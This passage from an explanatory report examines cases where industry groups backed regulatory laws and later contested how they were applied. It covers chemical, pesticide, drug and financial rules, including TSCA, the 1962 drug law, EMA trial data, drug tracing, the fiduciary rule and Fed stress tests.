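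On the framework rule, ACC's defence is fairly strong. It supported the 2017 version, criticised the 2024 version and backed the proposal to change back, so its preferences have stayed the same while the EPA's have changed. ACC also criticises the agency under friendly administrations. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Risk Evaluation for Plastic Chemical Blasted From All Sides* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ACC objected to a draft evaluation of 1,2-dichloroethane, a chemical used to make plastic, saying it did not meet the Act's requirement to use the best available science. This could mean that ACC cares about scientific standards whoever is in power, or that it tends to resist findings of risk.

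The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) has a stronger case on fees. The Act lets the EPA charge companies for reviewing the safety tests it orders, and directs it to recover about a quarter of certain programme costs through fees. In 2018, the agency proposed a charge that would cover only 3.5% of its costs for ordering and reviewing tests. According to EDF's Richard Denison, the American Chemistry Council (ACC) objected to paying anything because companies already pay for the tests. ACC's argument may be reasonable as policy, but Congress had clearly authorised the fee. Denison complained that ACC had been "all for this" during the negotiations.

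The 2026 bills are even harder to reconcile with ACC's claim that only the implementation went wrong. In January, Republicans on a House committee released a draft that would change the Act's central requirement. The Act requires the EPA to restrict a chemical until it no longer presents an unreasonable risk. Under the draft, the EPA would have to "minimize" the risk only "to the extent reasonably feasible".

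For the invented solvent, current law requires the EPA to cut workers' dose from metal degreasing to 10 units, by banning that use if nothing else works. The House draft would let the agency allow a dose of 20 if a lower one was not reasonably feasible. Latham & Watkins warns that this could bring back the kind of cost comparison that made the 1976 law difficult to apply.

ACC called the House draft "a vital opportunity to get TSCA working as intended" and summed up its aim as "Improve, not reopen". ACC may not endorse every clause, but the draft would weaken a duty central to the 2016 compromise, so ACC's praise for it supports EDF's charge more than the dispute over whole chemicals does.

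ACC also welcomed two narrower proposals that would largely settle the argument about protective equipment in the industry's favour. A Senate committee's draft would mostly speed up reviews of new chemicals, but it would also have the EPA presume that workers are protected if a company shows that effective safety measures are in routine use, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Sound Science Act, introduced by Senator Pete Ricketts, would forbid the EPA to assume that employers break workplace safety law.

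Aidala (2026) reports in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* that the bills' prospects worsened in November 2026, when Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Environmental groups had already been urging Democrats not to agree to changes to the Act.

### The safety margin for children in pesticide law

Pesticide makers had a similar dispute over the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which the industry broadly supported. The Act exempted pesticide residues from a 1958 rule that barred cancer-causing additives from processed food in any amount. In exchange, it required "an additional tenfold margin of safety" to protect infants and children.

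If animals show no harm from a pesticide at 100 units, regulators usually divide that dose by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. This gives a safe dose of 1 unit. The children's margin lowers it to 0.1, which may rule out some uses of the pesticide.

The EPA may replace the tenfold margin with a different one "only if, on the basis of reliable data, such margin will be safe" for children. Manufacturers argued that the extra margin was unnecessary for products they had tested thoroughly, while environmental groups wanted the EPA to apply it unless the evidence for an exception was strong. One of those groups, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the EPA's assessments of the insecticide dichlorvos. In *Natural Res. Def. Council v. EPA* (2011), the Second Circuit set aside part of the EPA's decision because the agency had not explained why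 it did not use the full tenfold margin in some of its calculations.

Congress had written the exception into the law, so a manufacturer that asked for a smaller safety margin was not necessarily going back on its support for the law. The strength of its request depended on its data on children.

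## Which drug safety rules did manufacturers accept and then contest?

Drug manufacturers have also contested rules made under laws they accepted, though there is less evidence that they supported those laws than there is for tobacco or chemical companies. Their American trade association sued three times over how the FDA applied the drug law of 1962. The first suit made it easier for companies in every industry to challenge a rule before it is enforced. In Europe, two companies sued in 2013 to stop a regulator from releasing trial documents, a few months before the industry promised to share more trial data. In the United States, businesses that make, ship and dispense drugs have needed extra years to comply with a drug-tracing law that many of them had wanted.

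| Dispute | Support on record | Was the contested duty in the law? | Remedy sought | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic names, from 1963 | Industry accepted a compromise | Only in part | Court order against the rule | Supreme Court allowed the suit but did not rule on the duty |
| Proof that drugs work, 1969–1970 | Association's chairman endorsed the principle | Yes | Court order against the rule | Industry won on procedure, then lost on substance |
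| European trial documents, from 2013 | Voluntary principles, issued after the suits | Yes, with an exception for commercial interests | Ban on release | AbbVie withdrew after a compromise |
| Drug tracing, from 2023 | Industry coalition lobbied for the law | Yes | More time | FDA granted it repeatedly |

### What the industry supported in 1962

From 1938, a company had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led an investigation of drug prices, wanted to require proof of effectiveness and to make drugs cheaper.

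The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association (PMA), whose members made more than 90% of the country's prescription drugs, publicly supported the requirement for proof. Its chairman, Eugene Beesley of Eli Lilly, told Kefauver's subcommittee that "before introducing a new drug" a manufacturer should have to give the FDA substantial evidence that it was safe and produced the results claimed. The US District Court for the District of Delaware later quoted this testimony when it ruled against the association in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970).

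PMA was less willing to let the FDA judge the evidence. In June 1962, Theodore Klumpp, a PMA board member and former FDA medical director, told a House committee that a finding by qualified clinicians that a drug worked should be enough. When experts disagreed, he said, the "FDA should not be the arbiter". His testimony appears in the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*, which collects warnings against the law and probably omits friendlier remarks.

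Kefauver first wanted to ban brand names, according to *The Case for Reforming Drug Naming*, but the industry strongly opposed him. He had to accept a compromise under which companies kept their brand names and the FDA could assign each drug a generic name, which identifies the active ingredient regardless of who makes the drug.

Kefauver's original bill did not have enough support in the Senate. After the scandal over thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, Congress passed a heavily revised bill in October 1962 that emphasised safety and effectiveness. *Orphans in the Market* notes that the revised bill dropped most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. The manufacturers therefore avoided much of what they disliked, but the FDA gained the power that Klumpp had opposed.

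### The generic name at every mention

The 1962 law required labels to print a drug's generic name "prominently" and in type at least half as large as the brand name. Congress wanted doctors and patients to notice that many familiar brands were identical to cheaper drugs, so this requirement was more about prices than safety. In June 1963, the FDA issued a rule requiring the generic name to accompany the brand name every time the brand name appeared on labels and in advertisements.

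If an eight-page brochure used a brand name 40 times, the FDA's rule required the generic name 40 times too. A company might satisfy the word "prominently" by printing the generic name once in a conspicuous place, or perhaps once on each page.

PMA and 37 manufacturers asked the US District Court for the District of Delaware to declare that the FDA had exceeded its authority and to stop it from enforcing the rule. They won in *Abbott Laboratories v. Celebrezze* (1964). Judge Caleb Wright acknowledged that Congress had given no guidance on how often the name should appear. But he reasoned that if the name had to appear every time, Congress would not have needed to require that it also be prominent.

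Wright's reasoning is open to question, because a company could print the generic name at every mention and still make it hard to notice. The FDA also relied on some evidence from the debates in Congress, where Kefauver explained why Congress had rejected an amendment that would have required the name only in the first place and the most conspicuous place. Both readings were reasonable, and Congress could have prevented the dispute by stating the requirement more clearly.

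There is less evidence that the manufacturers supported the law in this case. They accepted generic names as part of a compromise that saved their brands, which looks like a strategic concession. Without a public endorsement of the naming requirement, their suit does not meet the strict definition.

### How *Abbott* let companies sue early

*Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* is famous for a different question, which is whether the companies could sue before the government had tried to enforce the rule against them. An appeals court held that they could not, but the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in May 1967.

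The Court considered whether the issue was ready for a judge to decide and how much harm the companies would suffer by waiting. The issue was ready because the FDA had finished its rule and the dispute concerned only the meaning of the statute. Waiting would have harmed the companies because they would have had to either destroy and replace their printed material or keep using it and risk prosecution and the seizure of their drugs.

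The Court had already allowed some early challenges, including to broadcasting and transport rules. In *Abbott*, it turned those decisions into a general approach, under which courts should hear such cases unless there is "clear and convincing evidence" that Congress intended otherwise. On the same day, in *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Assn* (1967), it let cosmetics makers bring an early challenge to FDA rules on colour additives.

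Government lawyers warned that early suits would delay enforcement. The Court replied that one case covering nearly the whole industry could settle the matter faster than many prosecutions. It added that a lawsuit does not by itself suspend a rule, and that the companies had apparently not asked for a suspension. Justice Abe Fortas dissented, warning that early suits could halt programmes important to public welfare, according to Lexplug's *Gardner v. Toilet Goods Association*.

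In 2025 a Texas judge postponed the FDA's cigarette health warnings, which supports Fortas's objection. The majority had thought a judge would surely refuse to postpone a rule if the government showed that delay would harm public health.

*Abbott* also affects how to judge lawsuits by companies that once supported a law. Without early review, a company that thought a rule unlawful might have to break it and wait to be prosecuted, which would look bad after a public endorsement. The Court noted that drug companies depend on public confidence. Since 1967, companies have usually been able to sue before a rule is enforced, so an early suit is a normal way to test a rule and weak evidence of hostility to the law. Early review has also made a challenge less embarrassing for companies that never wanted the law to work.

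The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the generic name had to appear every time the brand name did. The FDA later settled on requiring the generic name whenever a label features the brand name, but generally not at each mention in the running text.

### What counts as proof that a drug works

The second dispute concerned the part of the law that PMA's chairman had endorsed. Congress required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness and defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The FDA had to apply this test to drugs it had approved on safety alone between 1938 and 1962.

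About 4,000 of these products were still on sale, far more than the FDA could review alone. In 1966, it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and 30 panels of six experts examined the evidence. The panels judged about 7% of the products (roughly 280) ineffective and gave most of the others mixed verdicts such as "possibly effective".

In September 1969, after courts had blocked two attempts to remove antibiotics from the market, the FDA described for the first time what a well-controlled study had to include. The rule took effect immediately, without a comment period. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association (PMA) sued and won in the federal district court in Delaware (*PMA v. Finch*, 1970). The court found that the FDA should have let the industry comment first because the rule substantially changed the agency's earlier practice.

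This was a real procedural fault, and the FDA corrected it within four months. It proposed a similar rule, considered comments from PMA and others, and issued the final version in May 1970. A study had to:

- state its objectives clearly
- select suitable patients and divide them into comparable groups
- limit bias among both patients and observers
- compare the drug's effects using one of four recognised methods
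- explain how the researchers analysed the results.

PMA appeared to agree that these criteria were sound for entirely new drugs. For older drugs, it wanted the FDA to accept weaker evidence from doctors' experience and to give companies more time for trials. It also argued that testing most of the older drugs would waste resources and that there were too few clinical investigators to do it.

PMA then sued again, seeking an injunction to stop the FDA from using the new rule. It argued that Congress had meant to allow any drug that a substantial number of experts believed effective, even if most experts disagreed.

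The history of the law gave this argument some support, since the Senate Judiciary Committee had decided that a company need not persuade the majority of experts. But after President Kennedy objected that an undefined standard of "substantial evidence" was inadequate, the committee added the requirement for well-controlled studies. Under the law as passed, experts could disagree about what such studies showed, but their opinions could not replace the studies. The US District Court for the District of Delaware upheld the rule in October 1970 and found that Congress had intended "no double standard" for old and new drugs.

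PMA also objected that a company could lose its approval without a hearing if it had not first identified a suitable study. The court thought a hearing would be "a futile exercise" if no such study existed. Holding a hearing for every disputed product could have kept hundreds of ineffective drugs on sale for years.

Of the disputes over the 1962 law, this one fits the strict definition best. PMA's defence is that Beesley had spoken only about new drugs, and its later comments were consistent with that. But the law expressly let the FDA withdraw older drugs that lacked substantial evidence, so PMA was fighting a duty Congress had imposed. PMA's second suit also makes it less likely that it objected only to how the rule was made, since the FDA had by then held the comment period PMA had asked for.

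### Trial data in Europe

In the European dispute, the lawsuits came before the industry's statement of support. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, had been releasing company documents on request. Between November 2010 and the spring of 2013, it released over 1.9 million pages, and nobody had challenged the policy in court by then.

AbbVie and InterMune were the first manufacturers to sue the European Medicines Agency (EMA) over data confidentiality. AbbVie, which had recently separated from Abbott Laboratories, wanted to protect documents about Humira, an arthritis drug that was then the world's best-selling medicine. InterMune's case concerned Esbriet, a drug for lung disease. Sheridan (2013) reported in *AbbVie, InterMune Sue EMA on Data Confidentiality* that the suits could also derail the agency's plan to introduce a broader transparency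 policy in January 2014.

In April 2013, a European court temporarily barred the EMA from releasing the disputed reports on two drugs. On legal advice, the agency also began refusing requests for trial data on other approved medicines, according to the BMJ article *European drug agency's attempts to improve transparency stalled by legal action* (2013). Its lawyers feared that continuing its general policy would expose it to suits from more companies.

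In July 2013, the main European and American trade associations for research-based drug companies published principles on sharing trial data. They promised that, from January 2014, companies would share data on individual patients with qualified researchers who asked, and would publish summaries of trial reports after a medicine's approval.

The principles and the lawsuits concerned different kinds of access, so a company could consistently support one kind and oppose the other. Under the principles, companies would handle requests from researchers and could protect confidential commercial information. Under the EMA's policy, the agency decided what to release, and competitors could request the documents too. A company that favoured openness in research might still object to helping its rivals. The principles also let the industry claim credit for openness while keeping more control over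 what was disclosed.

EU law gives the public a right to documents but makes an exception for commercial interests. AbbVie and InterMune relied on that exception, and the dispute was about how much it covered. The associations had endorsed voluntary sharing, not the EMA's policy, and their statement doesn't show what either company wanted. The dispute therefore falls outside the strict definition.

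In late 2013, a higher court annulled the temporary orders the companies had won (Pharmafile, *Court annuls EMA data decision*, 2013). AbbVie withdrew both of its cases the following spring (Pharmafile, *AbbVie drops EMA legal case after compromise*, 2014). Daghlian, in *AbbVie Drops Attempt to Block EU Clinical Trial Transparency Effort*, writes that the EMA had accepted redacted documents and AbbVie's reasons for the redactions. She adds that other drug companies, including Johnson & Johnson and GlaxoSmithKline, had taken the lead in making trial data available.

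AbbVie said that a "significant portion" of the data would become public. In *Abbvie withdraw case against European Medicines Agency*, Murray (2014) cautioned that companies always present case outcomes in the best light, and that outside experts would have to judge whether the released documents were useful. Because of the settlement, the court would not use AbbVie's case to define commercial confidentiality.

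InterMune dropped its request for a temporary order but, as the BMJ reported, still wanted the court to prohibit disclosure. In January 2020, the EU's highest court rejected another company's challenge, brought by PTC Therapeutics, to the EMA's decision to release a trial report. The court found that the agency did not have to presume such reports confidential.

### Tracing every package

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 aims to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of American pharmacies. A coalition that included manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies lobbied for it, partly because California was preparing its own tracing requirements and the companies preferred one national system. The Act preempted state tracing laws and, in return, required the companies to build an electronic tracing system over ten years.

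Each package carries a barcode with a product number, a serial number, a lot number and an expiry date, according to the compliance firm Freyr. When a manufacturer sells the package to a wholesaler, it must send an electronic record of the sale, and the wholesaler does the same when it sells to a pharmacy. A pharmacy that suspects a counterfeit can check whether the manufacturer issued that serial number. Investigators can use the records to trace the package back through its earlier owners.

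The final stage was due to begin in November 2023, but the FDA has postponed it several times.

| FDA decision | Who received more time | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The whole supply chain | November 27, 2024 |
| June 2024 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2026 |
| October 2024 | Manufacturers and repackagers | May 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Wholesalers | August 27, 2025 |
| October 2024 | Larger pharmacies | November 27, 2025 |
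| August 2026 | Small pharmacies | November 27, 2027 |

The first postponement followed input from pharmacy organisations, according to *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement* in Becker's Hospital Review. The October 2024 extensions covered companies that had set up data connections with their trading partners or had documented their efforts to do so. Staggering the deadlines made sense because a wholesaler cannot pass on data it has not received from the manufacturer.

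A pharmacy counts as small if the company that owns it has 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians. The exemption is automatic, and ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* explains that these pharmacies and their suppliers can keep using their current methods while it lasts. Other companies must apply for a waiver, and the law firm Faegre Drinker warned clients in 2024 that applying would not suspend their duties.

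### Is asking for time the same as opposing the rule?

Asking for more time to comply counts as fighting a law's application, but it can have a good technical reason. To trace drug packages, a pharmacy needs suppliers that send accurate data and software that can read it, whereas a company can print a larger warning label on its own. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) describes tracing individual packages as a persistent problem, particularly for smaller pharmacies with fewer resources.

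Small pharmacies can also point to the law, which requires the FDA to assess whether they can trace packages electronically. NCPA, which represents independent pharmacists, explains this requirement in *FDA surveying feasibility of DSCSA electronic tracking for small dispensers* (2026). The FDA was still surveying pharmacies in September 2026, almost three years after the original deadline, so the agency is partly responsible for the latest extension.

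Under the exemption, small pharmacies must still deal only with authorised trading partners, investigate suspect products and keep access to transaction records, according to NCPA's *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026). Some small pharmacies may not have wanted the Act that the industry coalition supported.

Still, by November 2027 small pharmacies will have had four extra years to comply. Businesses that prepared on time have paid for systems that some of their customers cannot fully use. Repeated extensions also give pharmacies less reason to invest before the next deadline. According to RXinsider's *What's The BUZZ?*, the FDA has warned that the exemptions do not justify delaying efforts to comply.

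The FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* lists what has been useful in past waiver requests: the steps a company has already taken, why it needs more time and the steps it will take to comply fully. These details may help show whether a company is working towards compliance, because one that only wants to avoid the duty would find it harder to document completed work than to complain about the deadline.

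The assessment could show more clearly whether technical difficulty explains the delays. More than 500 small pharmacies and other dispensers answered the FDA's survey, and the agency plans to publish its report for comment and hold a public meeting. If the report finds small pharmacies can trace packages at a reasonable cost and they still ask for an exemption, technical difficulty will be a much less convincing explanation. If it finds they cannot, the delays will look more like an attempt to correct an unrealistic timetable.

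## Why do financial firms sue over reforms they said they supported?

Financial trade associations often back a reform in general terms and then sue when an agency writes the details. The securities industry asked for a single duty to act in investors' interests, then helped defeat one that a different regulator imposed. Hedge fund managers accepted registration with the government and later sued over rules on how they deal with investors. Banking groups say they support stress tests, the Federal Reserve's annual check on whether large banks could survive a severe recession, but they sued over how the Fed runs them.

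### The duty the securities industry asked for

In 2009, American law held investment advisers and brokers to different standards. Advisers owed their clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the client's interests first. Brokers, who usually earn commissions on what they sell, generally had to recommend only suitable products. If two funds both suited a customer, a broker could recommend the one that paid the higher commission.

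The Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), Wall Street's main trade association, wanted one standard for both. On March 10, 2009, its president, Tim Ryan, told the Senate Banking Committee that terms such as "fiduciary duty" confused investors and proposed a "universal standard of care" instead, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA* (2009). By July, SIFMA had accepted the word "fiduciary". Its executive vice president, Randolph Snook, said in testimony for a July 17 House hearing that it "strongly supports" a new federal fiduciary standard that "supersedes and improves upon" the existing ones, according to InvestmentNews' *SIFMA backs fiduciary standard for all advisers, exec testifies before House committee* (2009).

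It was unclear how strong this new duty would be. ThinkAdvisor's *Despite SIFMA Talk, Caveat Emptor Lives* (2009) objected that many parts of the plan would let customers sign away their protections or let firms get exemptions. SIFMA was much clearer about who should write the standard, recommending in comments to the House Financial Services Committee that Congress direct the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates brokers and investment advisers, to do it.

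Section 913 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave SIFMA part of what it wanted. It allowed the SEC to write a uniform standard but did not require one, and it provided that earning commissions would not in itself breach the standard. In September 2011, SIFMA told a House subcommittee that it still supported a uniform duty. Its conditions were that the standard protect investors, preserve their choices, be cost-effective and "business model neutral", and avoid duplicating other regulation (Hamilton, 2011).

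### The Labor Department's version

The Labor Department issued its own rule in April 2016 without waiting for the SEC, according to the law firm Orrick. The department oversees workplace pensions under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) and interprets the tax code's conflict-of-interest rules for individual retirement accounts (IRAs). These laws forbid a fiduciary to take payments that create a conflict of interest, including many commissions, unless the department grants an exemption.

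Since 1975, the Labor Department had generally treated people as fiduciaries only if they gave a saver advice regularly. The 2016 rule covered most paid recommendations about retirement money, even one-off advice. The department had good reason to make the change, because moving a pension into an IRA may be the largest financial decision a person ever makes, and the broker who recommends it may never advise that person again.

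The rule came with two new exemptions and amendments to six existing ones, according to October Three's *Fifth Circuit Vacates DOL Fiduciary Rule*. Under the most important exemption, a firm could still earn commissions on IRAs if it signed a contract promising to act in the customer's best interest. The contract could not bar customers from joining a class action, in which many people sue together.

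| | SIFMA's proposal, 2009–2011 | Labor Department's rule, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice covered | Personalised advice to individuals about securities | Advice about retirement savings, including some insurance products |
| Regulator | SEC | Labor Department |
| Commissions | Compatible with brokers' existing business models | Forbidden unless the firm met the terms of an exemption |
| Legal exposure | One federal standard in place of differing federal and state ones | IRA customers could sue for breach of contract, alone or as a class |

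The right to sue could cost firms a lot of money. Suppose brokers at one firm recommend an overpriced product to 10,000 customers, who lose $2,000 each. Almost none would hire a lawyer to recover $2,000, but as a class they could claim $20 million. The department wanted the threat of lawsuits because it had little power to punish firms over IRAs. Firms feared that customers would sue over reasonable advice that turned out badly, and that state courts would disagree about what "best interest" meant. SIFMA had asked for a federal standard in 2009 partly to avoid such differences between states.

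SIFMA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other associations asked a federal court in Texas to cancel the Department of Labor's rule. They argued that the department had exceeded its authority, in particular by imposing contract terms that no statute authorised, according to Justia's *Chamber of Commerce of the USA v. United States Department of Labor* (2018). Reed Smith's *Fifth Circuit Decision* (2018) notes that the court upheld the rule, as had most other courts that considered it.

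On March 15, 2018, the Fifth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one and struck down the entire rule. Judge Edith Jones reasoned that Congress had used "fiduciary" in its traditional sense, which implies a relationship of trust and confidence. A salesperson who makes a single recommendation usually has no such relationship with the customer. She also pointed out that Congress let savers in workplace plans sue under ERISA, but for IRAs it relied mainly on a tax on forbidden transactions. The majority concluded that the department could not use an exemption to create a right to sue that Congress had left out.

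*5th Circuit Vacates DOL's Fiduciary Rule* (2018) reports that the majority found the rule unreasonable even under the *Chevron* doctrine, which then favoured agencies. Chief Judge Carl Stewart dissented. Two days earlier, another appeals court had rejected a narrower challenge to the rule's treatment of one type of annuity. Gibson Dunn (2018), the law firm that represented SIFMA, pointed out that the other court had not considered whether the department had the authority to issue the rule. The industry had lost in most courts, but one win was enough to overturn the rule.

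SIFMA's lawsuit does not meet the strict definition, because SIFMA had asked for an SEC standard under securities law but sued over a Labor Department rule under ERISA and the tax code. It had publicly stated its preference for the SEC almost seven years before the rule, so it did not invent that objection for the lawsuit.

The condition that the standard be "business model neutral" is more troubling. A duty to put customers first would probably reduce some brokers' income, and SIFMA could have used this condition to reject almost any version that did. A strict SEC standard would have tested SIFMA's support, but the SEC never wrote one. Its Regulation Best Interest, adopted in 2019, requires brokers to act in retail customers' best interest when they recommend investments but does not hold them to the full fiduciary duty that advisers owe.

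### From registering hedge funds to regulating their contracts

Hedge funds and private equity funds raise money from institutions and wealthy people, and Congress exempted them from most of the rules for funds that sell to the general public. Many of the firms that manage them, which the law calls advisers, had also avoided registering with the SEC. The SEC had adopted a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register, but a federal appeals court struck it down, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Registration of Fund Advisers; SEC Testifies in Support*.

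On May 7, 2009, the Managed Funds Association (MFA), which represents hedge fund managers, announced its support for mandatory SEC registration. Its president, Richard Baker, gave its views the same day in testimony for a House hearing, *Perspectives on Hedge Fund Registration* (Baker, 2009). He said hedge funds had not caused the financial crisis, according to the press release in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *MFA Supports Hedge Fund Registration* (2009). The Treasury had already called for registration in March, so MFA may have been going along with a law it thought inevitable.

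The law firm WilmerHale warned that the Treasury's draft bill could give the SEC wide discretion to redefine terms in the statute, and suggested that Congress consider limiting that discretion.

Dodd-Frank required most large private fund advisers to register. A registered adviser must file information about its business, keep records and let SEC staff inspect them. Registration doesn't generally determine what terms an adviser may offer investors.

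The SEC's rules of August 2023 did restrict those terms. They stopped advisers from giving some investors certain preferential rights to withdraw money or learn what a fund owned. Advisers also needed investors' consent to charge a fund for the cost of a government investigation, as Kramer Levin's *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Rule Regulating Private Funds Advisers* explains. Other provisions required regular statements of fees and performance.

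A hypothetical fund with $20 million in cash and $80 million in hard-to-sell loans shows why withdrawal rights matter. One investor owns a fifth of the fund and can withdraw with 30 days' notice, while everyone else must give 90 days. When borrowers start to default, the favoured investor leaves with all the cash, and the others are left with only the loans. The SEC wanted to prevent this. The industry could reply that the other investors are sophisticated, agreed to the 90 days and could have bargained for better terms.

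MFA and five other trade associations asked the Fifth Circuit to cancel the rules, arguing that the SEC had no authority to issue them. The agency relied on two provisions of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. One of these, section 211(h), lets it restrict certain "sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" to protect investors. Congress added that provision through section 913 of Dodd-Frank, which also allowed the SEC to write SIFMA's uniform standard.

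Freshfields' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC's New Private Fund Rules* reports that three judges unanimously cancelled the rules on June 5, 2024, finding that "no part" of them could stand. The judges read section 211(h) in the context of section 913, which deals with advice to "retail customers", meaning individuals who seek advice for personal purposes. On this reading, the power to restrict conflicts of interest does not extend to private funds. Congress had dealt with those funds in a separate part of Dodd-Frank, on registration and reporting.

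The SEC's reading had some support in the text. Congress wrote "retail customer" in a neighbouring provision but "investors" in section 211(h), and people who put money into a hedge fund are investors. The court gave more weight to the subject of the section as a whole.

The SEC's other source of authority was section 206(4), an older provision against fraud. The court found no close connection between the new rules and preventing fraud, according to JD Supra's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Vacates the SEC's Private Fund Adviser Rules*. The court reasoned that an adviser's client is the fund, so this provision requires the adviser to disclose information to the fund, not to the fund's investors.

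MFA has a stronger defence against the charge of hypocrisy than SIFMA does. It endorsed a specific duty, registration, and its lawsuit left that duty in place while challenging an extension of the SEC's power that MFA had never endorsed. Agreeing to inspections does not mean agreeing in advance to whatever the agency later decides, though a critic could say that an industry that accepts a regulator should expect more rules from it.

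### What a stress test computes

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. Regulators compare capital with the bank's assets, counting riskier assets more heavily. Many large banks had too little capital in the 2008 crisis. The first stress tests, in 2009, helped restore confidence in the banks, as House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025) recalled in a letter to the Fed's chair. The Dodd-Frank Act then required annual tests.

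The Fed devises a hypothetical severe recession, with figures for unemployment, house prices and other variables. Its models then estimate each bank's income, losses and resulting fall in capital over nine quarters. The 2026 test covered 32 banks and projected nearly $708 billion in losses. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026) projects that the banks' combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%, then recover to 12.7%.

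Since 2020, stress test results have also determined how much capital each bank needs. A bank's capital ratio must be at least 4.5% plus a "stress capital buffer", which is roughly the fall in that ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends. The buffer is at least 2.5%, and the very largest banks face a further surcharge.

Suppose a bank has $500 billion in risk-weighted assets, a capital ratio of 12% and planned dividends worth 0.5% of those assets. In the first year, the Fed's stress test shows its ratio falling to 9%. The next year, the Fed changes its model of credit card losses, and the test shows the same bank's ratio falling to 8%.

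| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2, averaged with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the capital ratio | 3% | 4% | 3.5% |
| Buffer, including dividends | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Total requirement | 8% | 9% | 8.5% |
| Capital required | $40 billion | $45 billion | $42.5 billion |

In year 2, the bank needs another $5 billion of capital, even though its business has not changed. It might respond by lending less or paying smaller dividends. If the Fed keeps the model secret, the bank cannot tell whether the new estimate is better or a mistake.

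### The case for secret models, and against them

The Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association (ABA), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two Ohio associations took this complaint to a federal court in Ohio on December 24, 2024. Bloomberg Government's *Banks Sue Fed in Challenge to How Stress Tests Are Conducted* (2024) reported that the suit did not seek to end the tests. The groups argued that the Administrative Procedure Act required the Fed to let the public comment on its models and scenarios, because these help determine banks' capital requirements.

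While suing the Fed over its stress tests, ABA said that it supported "stress testing as an important risk management tool" but that the Fed should be more transparent about how it conducts the tests (PYMNTS's *Bank Groups Sue Fed, Seeking 'Transparency' on Stress Testing Framework*). A statement of support that accompanies a lawsuit is weak evidence of actual support, because it also makes the lawsuit look more moderate.

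There is a serious argument for secrecy. Suppose two kinds of business loan would both lose 8% of their value in a real recession, but the Fed's model predicts 6% for one and 10% for the other. A bank that knows this can switch to the first kind and lower its buffer without becoming any safer. If all 32 banks do this, they will share a weakness that the test will not detect.

Banks can reply that if the Fed published its model, a bank or an academic could point out that both figures in this example should be 8%, and the Fed could correct them. Secrecy is also imperfect, because banks see their own results every year and can guess a lot about the models from them.

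In a dissent from a Fed decision, Fed governor Michael Barr (2026) raised the further objection that opening the models to public comment would "cause the tests to stagnate", because the Fed has to go through a slow procedure before it can respond to new risks. In September 2025, he had suggested separating capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). This would address much of the complaint about fairness, because a mistake in a secret model would no longer automatically cost a bank billions of dollars.

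### What the Fed changed

The Fed began to make concessions before the banks sued. On December 23, 2024, it announced that it would soon seek comment on making the stress tests more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile, citing changes in administrative law. Michelle Bowman, who later became the Fed's vice chair for supervision, regretted that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", as FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework* reports.

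The groups asked the court in March 2025 to rule in their favour without a trial. In May, they and the Fed jointly asked for the case to be paused, and the court agreed. The groups thought their resources "would be better spent" on the coming rulemaking, according to Banking Dive.

In October 2025, the Fed published detailed descriptions of its stress test models, including their equations and assumptions, and invited comments. It also proposed to consult the public every year on the scenarios and on any important change to the models. The banking groups called this "a good day for the rule of law" (Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*). In a later comment letter, summarised in the Financial Services Forum's *Fed Proposal Marks Progress in Improving Stress Test Transparency*, they welcomed the new process but asked for further changes to align capital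 charges with risk.

In February 2026, the Fed froze banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented from this decision because the buffers would no longer reflect banks' current risks. He also objected that several changes to the models had made the 2026 test less severe. The freeze itself may not have saved banks money. The 2026 test projected a combined fall in capital of only 1.6 percentage points, so new results might have lowered some buffers.

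The Fed adopted its final stress test rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). It will seek comment every year on the scenarios and important model changes. Banks with large trading businesses will face two hypothetical market shocks, and the worse result will count.

The Fed will also average each bank's results over two years, starting in 2028. It expects the changes to reduce year-to-year swings in capital requirements by about 50% without much effect on their overall level, according to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Averaging alone could account for that reduction. Each new result moves a two-year average by half the difference between it and the result it replaces, so if results vary independently from year to year, the typical change is half as large.

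Barr cast the only vote against the rules and warned that they would significantly weaken the tests. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official at the advocacy group Better Markets, thought the Fed should stop using this "increasingly hollow exercise" to set capital requirements and instead use it to look for weaknesses. All the large banks reportedly passed the 2026 test and then returned a record amount of money to shareholders.

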